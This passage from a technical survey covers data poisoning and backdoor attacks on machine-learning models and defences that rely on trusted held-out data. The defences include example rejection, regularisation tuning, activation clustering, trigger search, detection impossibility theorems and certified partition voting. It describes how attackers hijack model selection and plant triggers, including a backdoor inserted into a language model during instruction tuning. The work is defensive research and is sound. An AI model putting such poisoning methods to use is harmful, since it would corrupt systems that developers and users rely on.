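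*Model Selection Hijacking Adversarial Attack* (Pajola, Petrucci and colleagues, 2026) is a shorter version by the same team. When they replaced the whole validation set for handwritten digits, the procedure selected a model whose loss on clean data was 21 times that of the model it would otherwise have chosen. When they aimed for a slower model instead, the one selected was 3.8 times slower. On CIFAR-10 the loss rose by only 12 to 18%, and the attempt to select a slower model failed. A likely reason for the difference is the range of candidates, since this kind of attack can't make the procedure select anything worse than the worst candidate. The digit experiment had 180 networks with widely varying depths and learning rates, and some of them may hardly have learned the task.

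Developers using an untouched test set would immediately catch the inaccurate digit model, but they would catch the slow one only if they also timed it. The attack also requires a lot of access, since Petrucci and colleagues assume the attacker knows the training set and can edit the validation set. That access is most plausible for public datasets with fixed splits, which hundreds of projects reuse, as Pajola and colleagues point out.

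### Random label errors are less harmful

Many developers validate on imperfect labels without trouble, and Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) give a theoretical reason for this in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*. They assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, and that within each class the right label is more common than any particular wrong one. A classifier that always gave the true class would then have the highest expected accuracy on the noisy labels, equal to 1 minus the share of wrong ones.

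*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) likewise reports that accuracy on noisy validation labels reliably indicates when to stop training. However, *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) found that most methods did better when tuned on clean validation labels.

A backdoor violates the first assumption because whether a picture has a wrong label depends on whether it contains the trigger. All the pictures with the trigger may have the attacker's label, and the best way for a model to match those labels is to learn the backdoor. Attacks on groups violate the assumption in the same way.

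Accidental labelling errors can have a similar effect if they follow a pattern. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had people check suspicious labels in ten datasets, then scored 34 ImageNet models on just the mislabelled pictures. NASNet, a large network, came first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned the labellers' habits. The researchers used a ResNet-50 to find the suspicious labels, so the comparison may have favoured similar networks. Over the whole test set the ranking hardly changed, because the mislabelled pictures made up only 2.9% of it. If they had made up about 9%, ResNet-18 would have overtaken ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

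### Cross-validation on a poisoned collection

Cross-validation doesn't remove the bias, because every fold contains poisoned examples. In the example above, 50,000 pictures remain after the team sets the test set aside, and about 500 of them are poisoned. With five folds, each contains about 100 poisoned pictures. In each round, the network learns the trigger from about 400 of them and is scored on the other 100, where responding to the trigger counts as correct. The backdoored model's expected advantage is therefore still one percentage point. Averaging the rounds reduces the noise around that advantage, so the team is more likely to choose the backdoored model. With only 60 poisoned pictures, a single split gave the backdoored model a slight advantage, and cross-validation would make that advantage more consistent.

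Searching for wrong labels by cross-validation has the same weakness. Northcutt and colleagues flagged labels that contradicted the predictions of a network that hadn't trained on those examples. Their method assumes that label errors depend only on the true class. If the network learns the trigger from the other folds, it predicts the attacker's label for the held-out poisoned pictures, so the method doesn't flag them.

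### Collecting the test set from an independent source

The most direct remedy is to collect the validation and test sets from a source the attacker couldn't reach. In the example, both models would then score about 95%. The backdoored model would lose its advantage, but it wouldn't score worse than the clean one, because the new pictures don't contain the trigger. The remedy helps more against a group attack, because a model that misreads stop signs would again score lower when the test set contains correctly labelled ones.

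Building an independent test set requires a second round of collection and labelling, and its scores are harder to interpret. Accuracy fell on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets without any attack, so a team can't treat a lower score on the independent set as a sign of poisoning, though it can still use the set to compare models. The team also has to check that the sources are independent, because two scraped collections may both include pictures from the same expired domain.

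### Splitting by source or date

A team that can't collect new data can keep everything from one website, contributor or labeller in the same set. If all 600 poisoned pictures come from one website and go into training, the test set is clean. If they go into the test set instead, the model never learns the trigger, but 6% of the test labels are wrong. A model with 95% clean accuracy then scores only about 89.3%, a large enough drop that it would prompt someone to investigate.

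Splitting the data by source takes little work if records of each example's source exist, although scores will usually be lower because the model is tested on unfamiliar sources. The method fails when the attacker uses many accounts or domains, because some will end up on each side of the split.

If the team can say when the attack might have begun, it can split the data by date and use data from before that point for validation and testing, though this measures the model on older inputs. The split depends on when the team obtained its copy of each item, because the picture at an old web address may have been replaced recently.

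### Freezing and checksumming the held-out data

The team can store a fixed copy of the held-out sets, record a cryptographic hash of each file, and check the hashes before every evaluation. These checks would catch someone who later replaced validation examples, as in Pajola and colleagues' attack, provided that the attacker can't also change the recorded hashes. This requires almost nothing beyond storage space.

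Hashes protect only against changes made after the team computes them. In the example, all 100 poisoned test pictures would pass the check.

### Relabelling a sample

People can also check the labels by hand. In Northcutt and colleagues' study, crowd workers spent about 5 seconds on each ImageNet picture and experts about 67. At those speeds, checking 10,000 pictures once would take a crowd worker about 14 hours and an expert about 186. A crowd worker could check a random sample of 300 in 25 minutes, and if 1% of the pictures are poisoned, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one. But it would typically contain three, and three wrong labels in 300 could be ordinary mistakes. The same study found wrong labels on 0.5% of CIFAR-10's test pictures and 5.8% of ImageNet's validation pictures. To recognize the poisoning, the checkers would have to notice that the three pictures share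 a mark and a label.

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured how well such checks work. Its 48 annotators missed most of the poisoned pictures with intact labels, but did much better when the attacker had changed the labels. They missed about 8% of the pictures that only had a wrong label and 10.8% of those that had also been altered. They also flagged 9.13% of the clean pictures. At these rates, checking the whole test set in the example and discarding everything flagged would remove 89 of the 100 poisoned pictures and about 900 clean ones. The backdoor's advantage would fall from 1 point to about 0.12. But the annotators worked on sets that were 10% poisoned, and people may be less alert when only one picture in a hundred is bad.

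Zeng and colleagues propose an automatic alternative. Their method searches for a way to split the data so that a network trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other, then selects a small subset as clean. In their tests, this subset contained no poisoned examples under a wide range of attacks. Because the method uses the loss to choose examples, accuracy on the subset probably wouldn't be a fair estimate of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

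The few poisoned examples that survive a check matter most if the team then uses the held-out data to detect or repair poisoning. Zeng and colleagues tested several defences that rely on a small clean set. One detector caught 99.95% of poisoned pictures when its 100 reference pictures were all clean, but only 3.11% when one of them was poisoned. A method for removing backdoors cut the attack success rate from 97.4% to 12.58% with 1,000 clean pictures, but only to 81.82% when eight of the 1,000 were poisoned.

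## Using trusted held-out data to find or weaken poisoning

Developers who have trusted data, meaning labelled examples that they know the attacker could not tamper with, can use it to choose which training examples to keep, decide how to train, and check a finished model for a backdoor. They can also measure the model's average score on this data, but that is a poor way to detect a well-aimed attack.

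### Rejecting examples that lower accuracy

The most direct method is to measure how each training example affects accuracy on held-out data, and to discard the harmful ones. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues) introduced this as Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, to defend SpamBayes, a filter that scores an email by how often its words have appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. Once the filter has trained on these emails as spam, it blocks legitimate mail that uses the same words. About 100 such emails among 10,000 were enough to make the filter useless to most people.

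To judge one email, Nelson and colleagues drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages from the existing mail. They trained the filter with and without the email, compared the mistakes on the validation messages, and averaged the result over five draws. Every dictionary attack email reduced the number of legitimate validation messages classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8 out of roughly 25, while no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these numbers caught all the attack emails and flagged none of the 120 ordinary spam emails.

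The training sets were deliberately tiny because one email can have a large effect on the score among 21 but very little among 10,000. The validation messages also have to be clean. If they contained the attacker's examples, a poisoned email could raise the score, and RONI would keep it.

RONI failed against a second attack in the same paper, in which the attacker wants the filter to block one future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words likely to appear in the bid. Attackers who guessed only 30% of the words changed how the filter classified 60% of the target emails. RONI did not separate these attack emails from ordinary spam, because the email they affect isn't in the validation set. It misses backdoors for the same reason, since no validation example contains the trigger. The single poisoned pictures in the experiment with dogs and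 fish lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points on average, so a threshold strict enough to reject them would probably reject many clean ones too.

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) adapts the method to attacks on a single input by measuring each training example's effect on that input alone. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out that the defender must already know the target. This makes the variant more useful for investigating a suspicious mistake than for preventing one. Both versions can miss examples that do harm only in combination. The number of models to train also grows with the size of the training set, which is practical for a spam filter but not for a large neural network.

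### Choosing the strength of regularisation

Instead of removing examples, developers can train in a way that gives a few odd ones less influence. Regularisation adds a penalty for large parameters to the training loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\frac{e^{\lambda}}{2}\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The hyperparameter $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A classifier often needs large parameters to fit a few examples that contradict the rest, so a strong penalty makes the classifier less likely to fit them. But if the penalty is too strong, the classifier can't fit the genuine pattern either.

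Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, studied what happens when developers choose $\lambda$ on a trusted validation set. They assume the worst case, an attacker who knows the training data, the model and even the trusted examples, but can't alter the trusted examples. The attacker wants to lower overall accuracy. If $L_V$ is the loss on the trusted set, the two sides play

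$$\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{X_p}\;L_V\big(\theta^*(\lambda,X_p)\big)$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the parameters that training produces from the poisoned data $X_p$, the remaining clean data and the chosen $\lambda$. Earlier studies of such attacks had kept $\lambda$ fixed and concluded that regularisation gave little protection.

In a small example with 16 training points in each of two classes, one well-placed poisoned point moved the boundary of an unregularised classifier far from its proper place, but the boundary barely moved with a strong penalty. The best $\lambda$ on the trusted set was largest when the poisoned point was placed where it would otherwise have done the most damage.

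The main experiments used pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training pictures and 500 or 1,000 trusted ones. The attacker replaced up to 35% of the training pictures. Without regularisation, or with a $\lambda$ chosen on clean data before the attack, logistic regression's error rose steeply. A large fixed $\lambda$ limited the damage but gave worse results when there was no attack. With $\lambda$ chosen on the trusted set, the classifier did about as well as an unregularised one when there was no poisoning, and about as well as one with a large fixed $\lambda$ under heavy poisoning. The chosen $\lambda$ rose with the amount of poisoned data and then levelled off.

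Small neural networks also benefited, especially when each layer had its own penalty. An earlier paper by the same team, *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021), found the same pattern for logistic regression on the dog and fish pictures that Koh and Liang attacked. It advises organisations to retune their hyperparameters regularly, because the right values depend on the current attack.

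A larger trusted set doesn't always help the defender. The attacker designs the poisoned examples to raise the loss on the trusted set, and the larger that set is, the less they fit its peculiarities and the more they damage other inputs. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues chose $\lambda$ on trusted sets of different sizes and found that smaller sets gave lower final test error on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but higher error on CIFAR-10. This problem arises only if the attacker knows the trusted examples, which is a good reason to keep them secret.

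The method works only if the attack raises the loss on trusted data. A backdoor or an attack on one input barely changes that loss, so the developers would have no reason to choose a larger $\lambda$.

### Stopping before the model learns the attack

Training length can matter even for attacks that don't affect the validation score. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 examples of judging whether a text is favourable or toxic. They added 100 poisoned examples, which were negative texts that mentioned James Bond but were labelled positive. After ten passes through the data, the model gave the positive label to 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned Bond, averaged over 13 tasks it hadn't trained on.

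After two passes through the training data, the attack success rate was only 21.4%, and some of those successes may be ordinary errors. Stopping there lowered validation accuracy by 4.5 points. The model took longer to learn the poisoned examples than the main task because they contradict the rest of the data. Training for the full ten passes at a tenth of the learning rate had a similar effect. The attack succeeded 29.9% of the time, and validation accuracy fell by 8 points.

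Ordinary early stopping would not have helped, because validation accuracy was still improving after two passes and a developer following it would have kept training while the model learned the attack. Developers can use trusted data to measure how much accuracy they lose by stopping sooner, but not how much protection they gain. As Wan and colleagues note, they would have to accept the loss without knowing whether anyone had attacked them. Larger models also learned this attack in fewer passes, which leaves less time to stop.

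The delay in learning also suggests a way to find the poisoned examples. Wan and colleagues trained for two passes and then ranked the training examples by their loss. Discarding the 6.3% with the highest loss removed half of the poisoned examples. Retraining on the rest reduced attack success to 35.2% but also lowered validation accuracy by 3 points. With a model trained for six passes, however, they would have had to discard 53.2% of the data to remove half of the poisoned examples, which is no better than discarding data at random.

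### Clusters of internal features

Poisoned examples may also have different internal features from clean ones, even when the model gives both the same label. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) builds a filter on this idea. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of stop signs with yellow notes to the training data and labels them as speed limits. A network trained on this data classifies them as speed limits because it detects a stop sign and a note, but it classifies genuine speed-limit signs by their own appearance. The two kinds of picture should therefore produce different features in the last hidden layer.

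The filter trains a network on all the suspect data. For each class, it then collects the network's features for the training examples, compresses them to a few dimensions and divides them into two clusters. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the poisoned examples nearly always ended up in a different cluster from the clean ones.

The clustering step always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the developers still have to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

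- Retrain the network without the suspicious cluster and have it classify those examples. If it calls most of them stop signs, their speed-limit labels are probably the attacker's work.
- Compare the sizes of the clusters. Clean classes split into roughly equal halves, while a class that is 10% poisoned should give one cluster with about 10% of the examples.
- Calculate a silhouette score, which measures how clearly the two clusters are separated. A high score suggests poisoning.

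None of these tests requires trusted data, though clean examples help to decide what counts as a high silhouette score. Their main weakness is that they rely on poisoned examples being mislabelled. In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger only to correctly labelled pictures, so the features of the poisoned pictures may differ much less from those of other pictures in the same class.

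### Comparing with verified examples

SAGE (Han et al., 2026) is an alternative that requires a small set of training pictures that an expert has verified as either clean or poisoned. The main CIFAR-10 experiments use just 22, two clean pictures from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A classifier trained on so few examples would overfit badly, so SAGE instead compares pictures using features from a network trained on CIFAR-100, which the attacker hasn't touched.

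Let $g_j$ be 1 if verified picture $j$ is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and let $\mathrm{sim}(i,j)$ be the cosine similarity between the features of pictures $i$ and $j$. SAGE gives each unverified picture $i$ the score

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}}$$

and discards it if the score is at least 0.5. The constant $\tau$, which SAGE learns along with the features, determines how much more the closest matches count. Suppose a picture has similarity $s_p$ to both poisoned examples and $s_c$ to all 20 clean ones. SAGE then discards it if $2e^{\tau s_p}\ge 20e^{\tau s_c}$, which means that $\tau(s_p-s_c)$ must be at least $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. The picture has to resemble the poisoned examples clearly more than the clean ones, because the clean ones outnumber them.

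The table shows results for gradient matching on CIFAR-10, where 500 of the 50,000 pictures were poisoned and no pixel value was changed by more than 16. Deep k-NN discards pictures whose label differs from the most common label among pictures with similar features. EPIC discards pictures whose gradients are unlike any other picture's. META-SIFT is Zeng and colleagues' method for selecting clean data.

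| Defence | Pictures discarded | Poisoned pictures among them | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95 | 94.9 |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5 | 89.9 |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10 | 90.1 |
| META-SIFT | 1,000 | 51 | 40 | 89.5 |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5 | 87.9 |

SAGE found far more of the poisoned pictures than the other methods, but filtering can't explain the whole drop in attack success. Deep k-NN left 461 poisoned pictures in the training set, but attack success still fell to 10%. Accuracy also fell by 4.8 points after only 225 pictures were removed. Han and colleagues probably trained the undefended networks differently, which would make the first row a poor baseline. The transfer-learning results look more reliable, because accuracy changed less. In those tests, SAGE cut the success of the bullseye polytope attack from 100% to 0% with the same pixel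 limit, while accuracy fell by 0.8 points. On TinyImageNet, the same attack succeeded in two of 20 runs with SAGE and six without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Clean-label backdoors were harder to remove. The figures below are attack success rates, in percent, for attacks that each poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10. Narcissus computes an especially effective trigger, while the three Wicked attacks use fixed triggers but carefully choose which pictures to poison.

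| Backdoor | No defence | Activation clustering | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2 | 4.3 | 13.1 |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7 | 89.2 | 27.2 |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8 | 93.8 | 46.2 |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7 | 93.8 | 34.0 |

Activation clustering worked well against Narcissus but had no effect on the other three attacks. SAGE weakened all four, but Wicked-Blended still worked on nearly half of the pictures with the trigger. Another filter, FLARE, reduced the attacks' success rate to about 10% or less in every case, but it discarded so much clean data that accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%.

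Finding the two poisoned examples may be the hardest part of using SAGE. If 1% of the pictures are poisoned, a perfect inspector would need to look at about 200 to find two. Zeng and colleagues' annotators, who missed over 86% of poisoned pictures with intact labels, would need to inspect more than 1,400 and would wrongly flag about 130 clean ones. Finding examples for SAGE therefore requires much more careful inspection, perhaps after an incident has given investigators some idea of where to look. The choice of clean examples also matters. When Han and colleagues chose them at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE discarded about 1,500 to 2,200 clean pictures.

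SAGE also assumes that the poisoned pictures resemble one another. An attacker who expects such a filter could make them more varied, though this would probably weaken the attack. Han and colleagues haven't tested this, or what happens when one of the pictures verified as clean is actually poisoned.

### Searching the model for a trigger

Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no training data to filter. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, proposed a test for this situation that needs only the model and some clean labelled pictures. For each pair of classes $s$ and $t$, the defender looks for the smallest pattern $v$ that changes the model's answer from $s$ to $t$ on most of the trusted pictures:

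$$\min_{v}\;\|v\|\quad\text{such that}\quad\frac{1}{|V_s|}\sum_{x\in V_s}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+v)=t\}\ge r$$

Here $V_s$ is the set of trusted pictures from class $s$, and $r$ is the share of them that the pattern must change.

Adversarial examples show that a small pattern made for one picture can change almost any network's answer. Changing the answer for a whole class with a single pattern normally takes a much larger one. If the model has a backdoor, however, the trigger already works on the whole class, so a search for the smallest such pattern should find one no larger than the trigger. Xiang and colleagues compare the sizes of the patterns found for all pairs of classes and flag the model if one is unusually small.

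The linear classifier used earlier to explain backdoors illustrates the search. Its score was $w_1s+w_2t$, where $s$ (from −1 to 1) measured resemblance to a speed-limit sign, $t$ was 1 if there was a note, and a negative score meant "stop". A clean classifier with $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$ ignores notes, so a pattern that flips every stop sign has to raise $s$ by just over 1. With the backdoor, $w_2=2$, and the pattern can change both $s$ and $t$. Changing $s$ by $a$ and $t$ by $b$ raises the score by $a+2b$, which has to exceed 1. The shortest such change has a length of just over $1/\sqrt5$, or 0.45, which is less than half the change needed for the clean classifier.

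If the search indicates a backdoor, it also gives the developers the two classes involved and an estimate of the trigger. They can discard the model, or fine-tune it on pictures that contain the estimated trigger and have correct labels. But the number of searches grows quickly with the number of classes, from 90 ordered pairs for ten classes to 999,000 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Some classes are also so similar that a small pattern is enough to make even a clean model mistake one for the other, and Xiang and colleagues correct for this.

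The method assumes that one small pattern works on most pictures of a class. It isn't designed for visible objects such as glasses, which can change many pixels by a large amount. A trigger that varies from picture to picture may leave no common pattern to find, and an attack on a single input or a natural group has no trigger.

Tests like this also need to be tried on clean models. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) observes that researchers have evaluated almost all defences only on backdoored models, without reporting false alarms. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a test catches every backdoored model but also flags 5% of clean ones. The test would raise about 50 false alarms for every real backdoor. Xiang and colleagues' method at least lets the user set the rate of false alarms.

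### No detector works against every backdoor

Each of these detectors relies on an assumption about the attack, and Pichler and colleagues prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. In their model, a fair coin toss decides whether a training set of $N$ examples is clean or poisoned. If it is clean, every example comes from the clean distribution $P_0$. If it is poisoned, each example comes from the attacker's distribution $P_b$ with probability $\gamma$ and from $P_0$ otherwise. The detector has to determine whether the set is clean or poisoned, and guessing gives an error probability of one half.

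No one could distinguish $P_b$ from $P_0$ if they were the same, so the theorem covers only attacks in which they are very different. Their total variation distance must be at least $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ can be small. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of examples. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

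The detector in the theorem has the whole training set and exact knowledge of $P_0$, which is more than any amount of trusted data could provide. Even so, if there are infinitely many possible examples and $\beta$ is above zero, no detector can guarantee an error probability below one half, the rate from guessing, for every combination of clean data and attack.

With a finite number $|\mathcal{X}|$ of possible examples, a detector can guarantee an error probability of at most $\alpha$ only if the training set is large enough. When $|\mathcal{X}|$ is large, the requirement is approximately

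$$N\ge\sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over all the possibilities, and the attacker draws poisoned ones evenly from a secret, randomly chosen thousandth of those possibilities. The two distributions are then very different, with a distance of 0.999. But a detector without access to the secret set can't recognise any single example as poisoned. The only clue is that examples repeat more often than they would in clean data. As in the birthday problem, where 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday likely, repeats become common when $N$ is around the square root of the number of possibilities in the secret set.

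For an error probability of 10% and $\beta=0.001$, the bound requires at least $10^{942}$ training examples for MNIST and $10^{3697}$ for CIFAR-10. The minimum is about a billion for a set of census records and around ten for Iris, a dataset with a few measurements of each flower.

Detection may still work in practice despite this result. The theorem lets the attacker choose any distribution that differs enough from the clean one, even if the resulting attack doesn't work, so some of the undetectable changes may be harmless. However, Pichler and colleagues give an example of an effective attack that evades a simple detector, which examines the data along one known direction. The attacker shifts half of the 150 points and reverses their labels. This moves the classifier's boundary but leaves the points' distribution along that direction unchanged, so the detector finds nothing unusual.

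Several kinds of detection remain possible under the theorem. Developers can still detect attacks of a known type, such as those with one small trigger, because the detector needn't work against every distribution. They can also detect poisoned data that never overlap with clean data ($\beta=0$) if they know the clean distribution exactly and the training set contains at least one poisoned example. The yellow notes would be such a case if ordinary signs never had them, but developers can't establish that from a finite trusted set.

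Detection is also possible in general when the number of possible examples is small enough. Pichler and colleagues prove a condition that amounts to a minimum size for the training set. A detector with error probability $\alpha$ exists whenever

$$N>\frac{|\mathcal{X}|^2}{2\,\gamma^2\,(1-\beta)^2}\;\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{X}|}{\alpha}$$

If there are 100 possible examples, 10% of the data is poisoned and $\beta=0.001$, about 3.8 million training examples are enough for an error probability of 10%. Fewer may be enough, since this is only a sufficient condition.

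A third theorem applies to families of attacks for which a learner can work out, from clean samples alone, how to tell clean training sets from poisoned ones almost as well as possible. For such a family, a detector with the training set and enough trusted examples can come arbitrarily close to the error rate of one that knows both $P_0$ and $P_b$ exactly.

All three theorems concern detecting that someone has poisoned the data. They don't rule out training methods that limit how many predictions a given number of poisoned examples can change, even if the poisoning goes undetected.

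## Guarantees for individual predictions when poisoning is limited

Developers can limit the damage from poisoned examples without finding any of them. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training set into many disjoint parts, train one network on each, and label each new input by a vote among the networks. If the winning label leads by enough votes, an attacker who inserted only a few examples can't have changed the result, whatever those examples looked like.

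### One example, one vote

A hash function assigns each training example to one of $k$ parts. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by $k$. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so inserting a new example doesn't move the others. The new example changes only one part, and the networks trained on the other $k-1$ parts stay the same.

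This holds only if training is deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed. For a strict guarantee on graphics processors, the developers also have to make the arithmetic repeatable.

Let $v_c$ be the number of votes for the winning label $c$, and $v_{c'}$ the number for another label $c'$. At worst, one change to the training set moves one vote from $c$ to $c'$, which shrinks the lead by two. After $r$ changes, the lead is still at least $v_c-v_{c'}-2r$. Levine and Feizi number the labels and give ties to the lower number. The label $c$ therefore survives a lead of zero if its number is lower than that of $c'$, and otherwise needs a lead of at least one. Solving for $r$ gives the certificate, the number of changes that can't alter the prediction:

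$$r\;\le\;\left\lfloor\frac{v_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(v_{c'}+\mathbf{1}\{c'<c\}\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

Suppose that 250 networks vote on a traffic sign, with 180 votes for "stop", 60 for "speed limit" and 10 for other labels. A tie goes to the label with the lower number. If that label is "stop", the certificate is $120/2=60$, because sixty changes could at worst produce a tie at 120 votes each. If it is "speed limit", the same tie would change the result, so the certificate is $\lfloor119/2\rfloor=59$. Moving one of the ten other votes to "speed limit" helps the attacker less than moving a "stop" vote, because it shrinks the lead by one rather than two.

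Inserting or deleting an example counts as one change, but altering one counts as two, because its new pixels may send it to a different part. One part then loses the old version and another gains the new one. A certificate of 60 therefore covers 60 insertions but only 30 alterations, and a certificate of 59 covers 29 alterations. If the hash function ignores labels, changing only a label affects a single part, so it counts as one change.

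The developers can calculate the certificate from the data they have, even if that data is already poisoned. If the attacker made at most 60 changes, the clean training set is at most 60 changes away from the poisoned one, so the vote would have had the same result with the clean set. The developers still have to judge whether 60 is a realistic limit. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the method also protects against backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data.

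### What the certificates cost in accuracy

The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. Certified accuracy at $r$ changes is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate of at least $r$. The median certificate is the number of changes at which certified accuracy is 50%. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images in 43 classes.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of a single network (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Median certificate |
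|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97 | 95.85 | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54 | 93.36 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39 | 70.16 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17 | 55.65 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20 | 44.52 | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.94 | 89.20 | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.64 | 55.90 | 4 |

A certificate can't exceed half the number of parts, so large certificates need many parts, but more parts leave fewer examples for each network. With 3,000 parts, each MNIST network learns from about 20 digits and is wrong half the time, yet the vote is still right on 93% of the test set. CIFAR-10 is harder to learn from few pictures. Going from 50 parts to 250 raised the highest possible certificate from 25 to 125, but the median certificate fell from 9 to 5.

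The best CIFAR-10 result is about 24 percentage points below the accuracy of ordinary networks, which score about 94%. A certificate of nine would rule out an attack that inserts one picture, but not gradient matching with 500 altered pictures, which count as 1,000 changes. The certificates assume that the attacker uses all the allowed changes to target one input. An attacker who wanted to change many predictions at once might need different poisoned examples for each.

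The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. Because the pictures can then be trusted, Levine and Feizi first learn features from all of them without using the labels, and the separate networks need labels only for the last step. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, this version was 89.02% accurate, with a median certificate of 392 changed labels. It gives no protection against clean-label attacks.

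### Better votes and better certificates

In a plain vote, a network that picks neither of the top two labels adds nothing to the lead. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every network votes for whichever of the top two it scores higher. In the example with 250 networks, if eight of the ten remaining networks prefer "stop" to "speed limit", the lead grows from 120 to 126. The certificate is harder to calculate because the attacker might also knock "stop" out in the first round or bring a different rival into the second.

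The next table compares certified accuracy, in percent, for the two-round vote and an earlier method with overlapping parts, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022). Both methods train 16 times as many networks as a plain vote does on MNIST, and 32 times as many on the other datasets.

| Dataset and parts | Changes | Overlapping parts | Two-round vote |
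|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,200 | 100 | 92.75 | 92.70 |
| MNIST, 1,200 | 500 | 31.97 | 44.81 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 5 | 61.31 | 65.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 20 | 19.93 | 47.61 |
| GTSRB, 50 | 5 | 83.52 | 83.67 |
| GTSRB, 50 | 20 | 49.68 | 58.38 |

The 47.61% on CIFAR-10 needs some caution. With 16 networks per part instead of 32, the figure was only 27.47%. In every other case where Rezaei and colleagues doubled the number of networks per part for the two-round vote, certified accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

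Papers from 2026 still describe voting over parts as the best certified defence for pictures. In one of them, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) question whether so many parts are necessary. The usual certificate assumes that a single changed label is enough to flip a network's vote. They instead calculate how many changed labels it would take to flip each network's vote. For one type of network on CIFAR-10, they certified a median of 219 changed labels with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000 parts. Levine and Feizi had already reached 392 with a different classifier. However, a single model trained on all the data kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 changed labels, while a vote among 1,000 networks can't certify more than 500. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks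 and covers only label changes.

Voting works badly on some kinds of data. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, tried it on a network of linked documents in which only some have labels. Splitting the data into 80 parts cut accuracy from about 79% to 40%, because each model had too few labels. They recovered much of the loss by having the models label more documents. Their version of the theorem also shows that the units divided among the parts needn't be independent examples, as long as changing one unit doesn't move another to a different part. In principle, developers could therefore assign whole websites to parts, and a certificate of 60 would cover everything that 60 malicious websites had inserted.

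### An unchanged prediction and a correct one

A certificate means that poisoning didn't change the prediction, so a wrong prediction can still be certified if the networks would have misread the sign anyway. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) give an extreme example in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*: a classifier that answers "negative" whatever its training data. No amount of poisoning can change its predictions, so its certificates are unlimited.

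Balcan and colleagues can guarantee that a prediction is correct when the attacker has corrupted at most a share $\eta$ of the training examples and the true rule belongs to the learner's family of classifiers $\mathcal{H}$. The true rule makes no mistakes on the clean examples, so its training error on the poisoned set is at most $\eta$. The learner considers every classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ whose training error is at most $\eta$, which includes the true rule. If they all give the same label to a new input, that label must be correct. Otherwise, the learner makes no guarantee.

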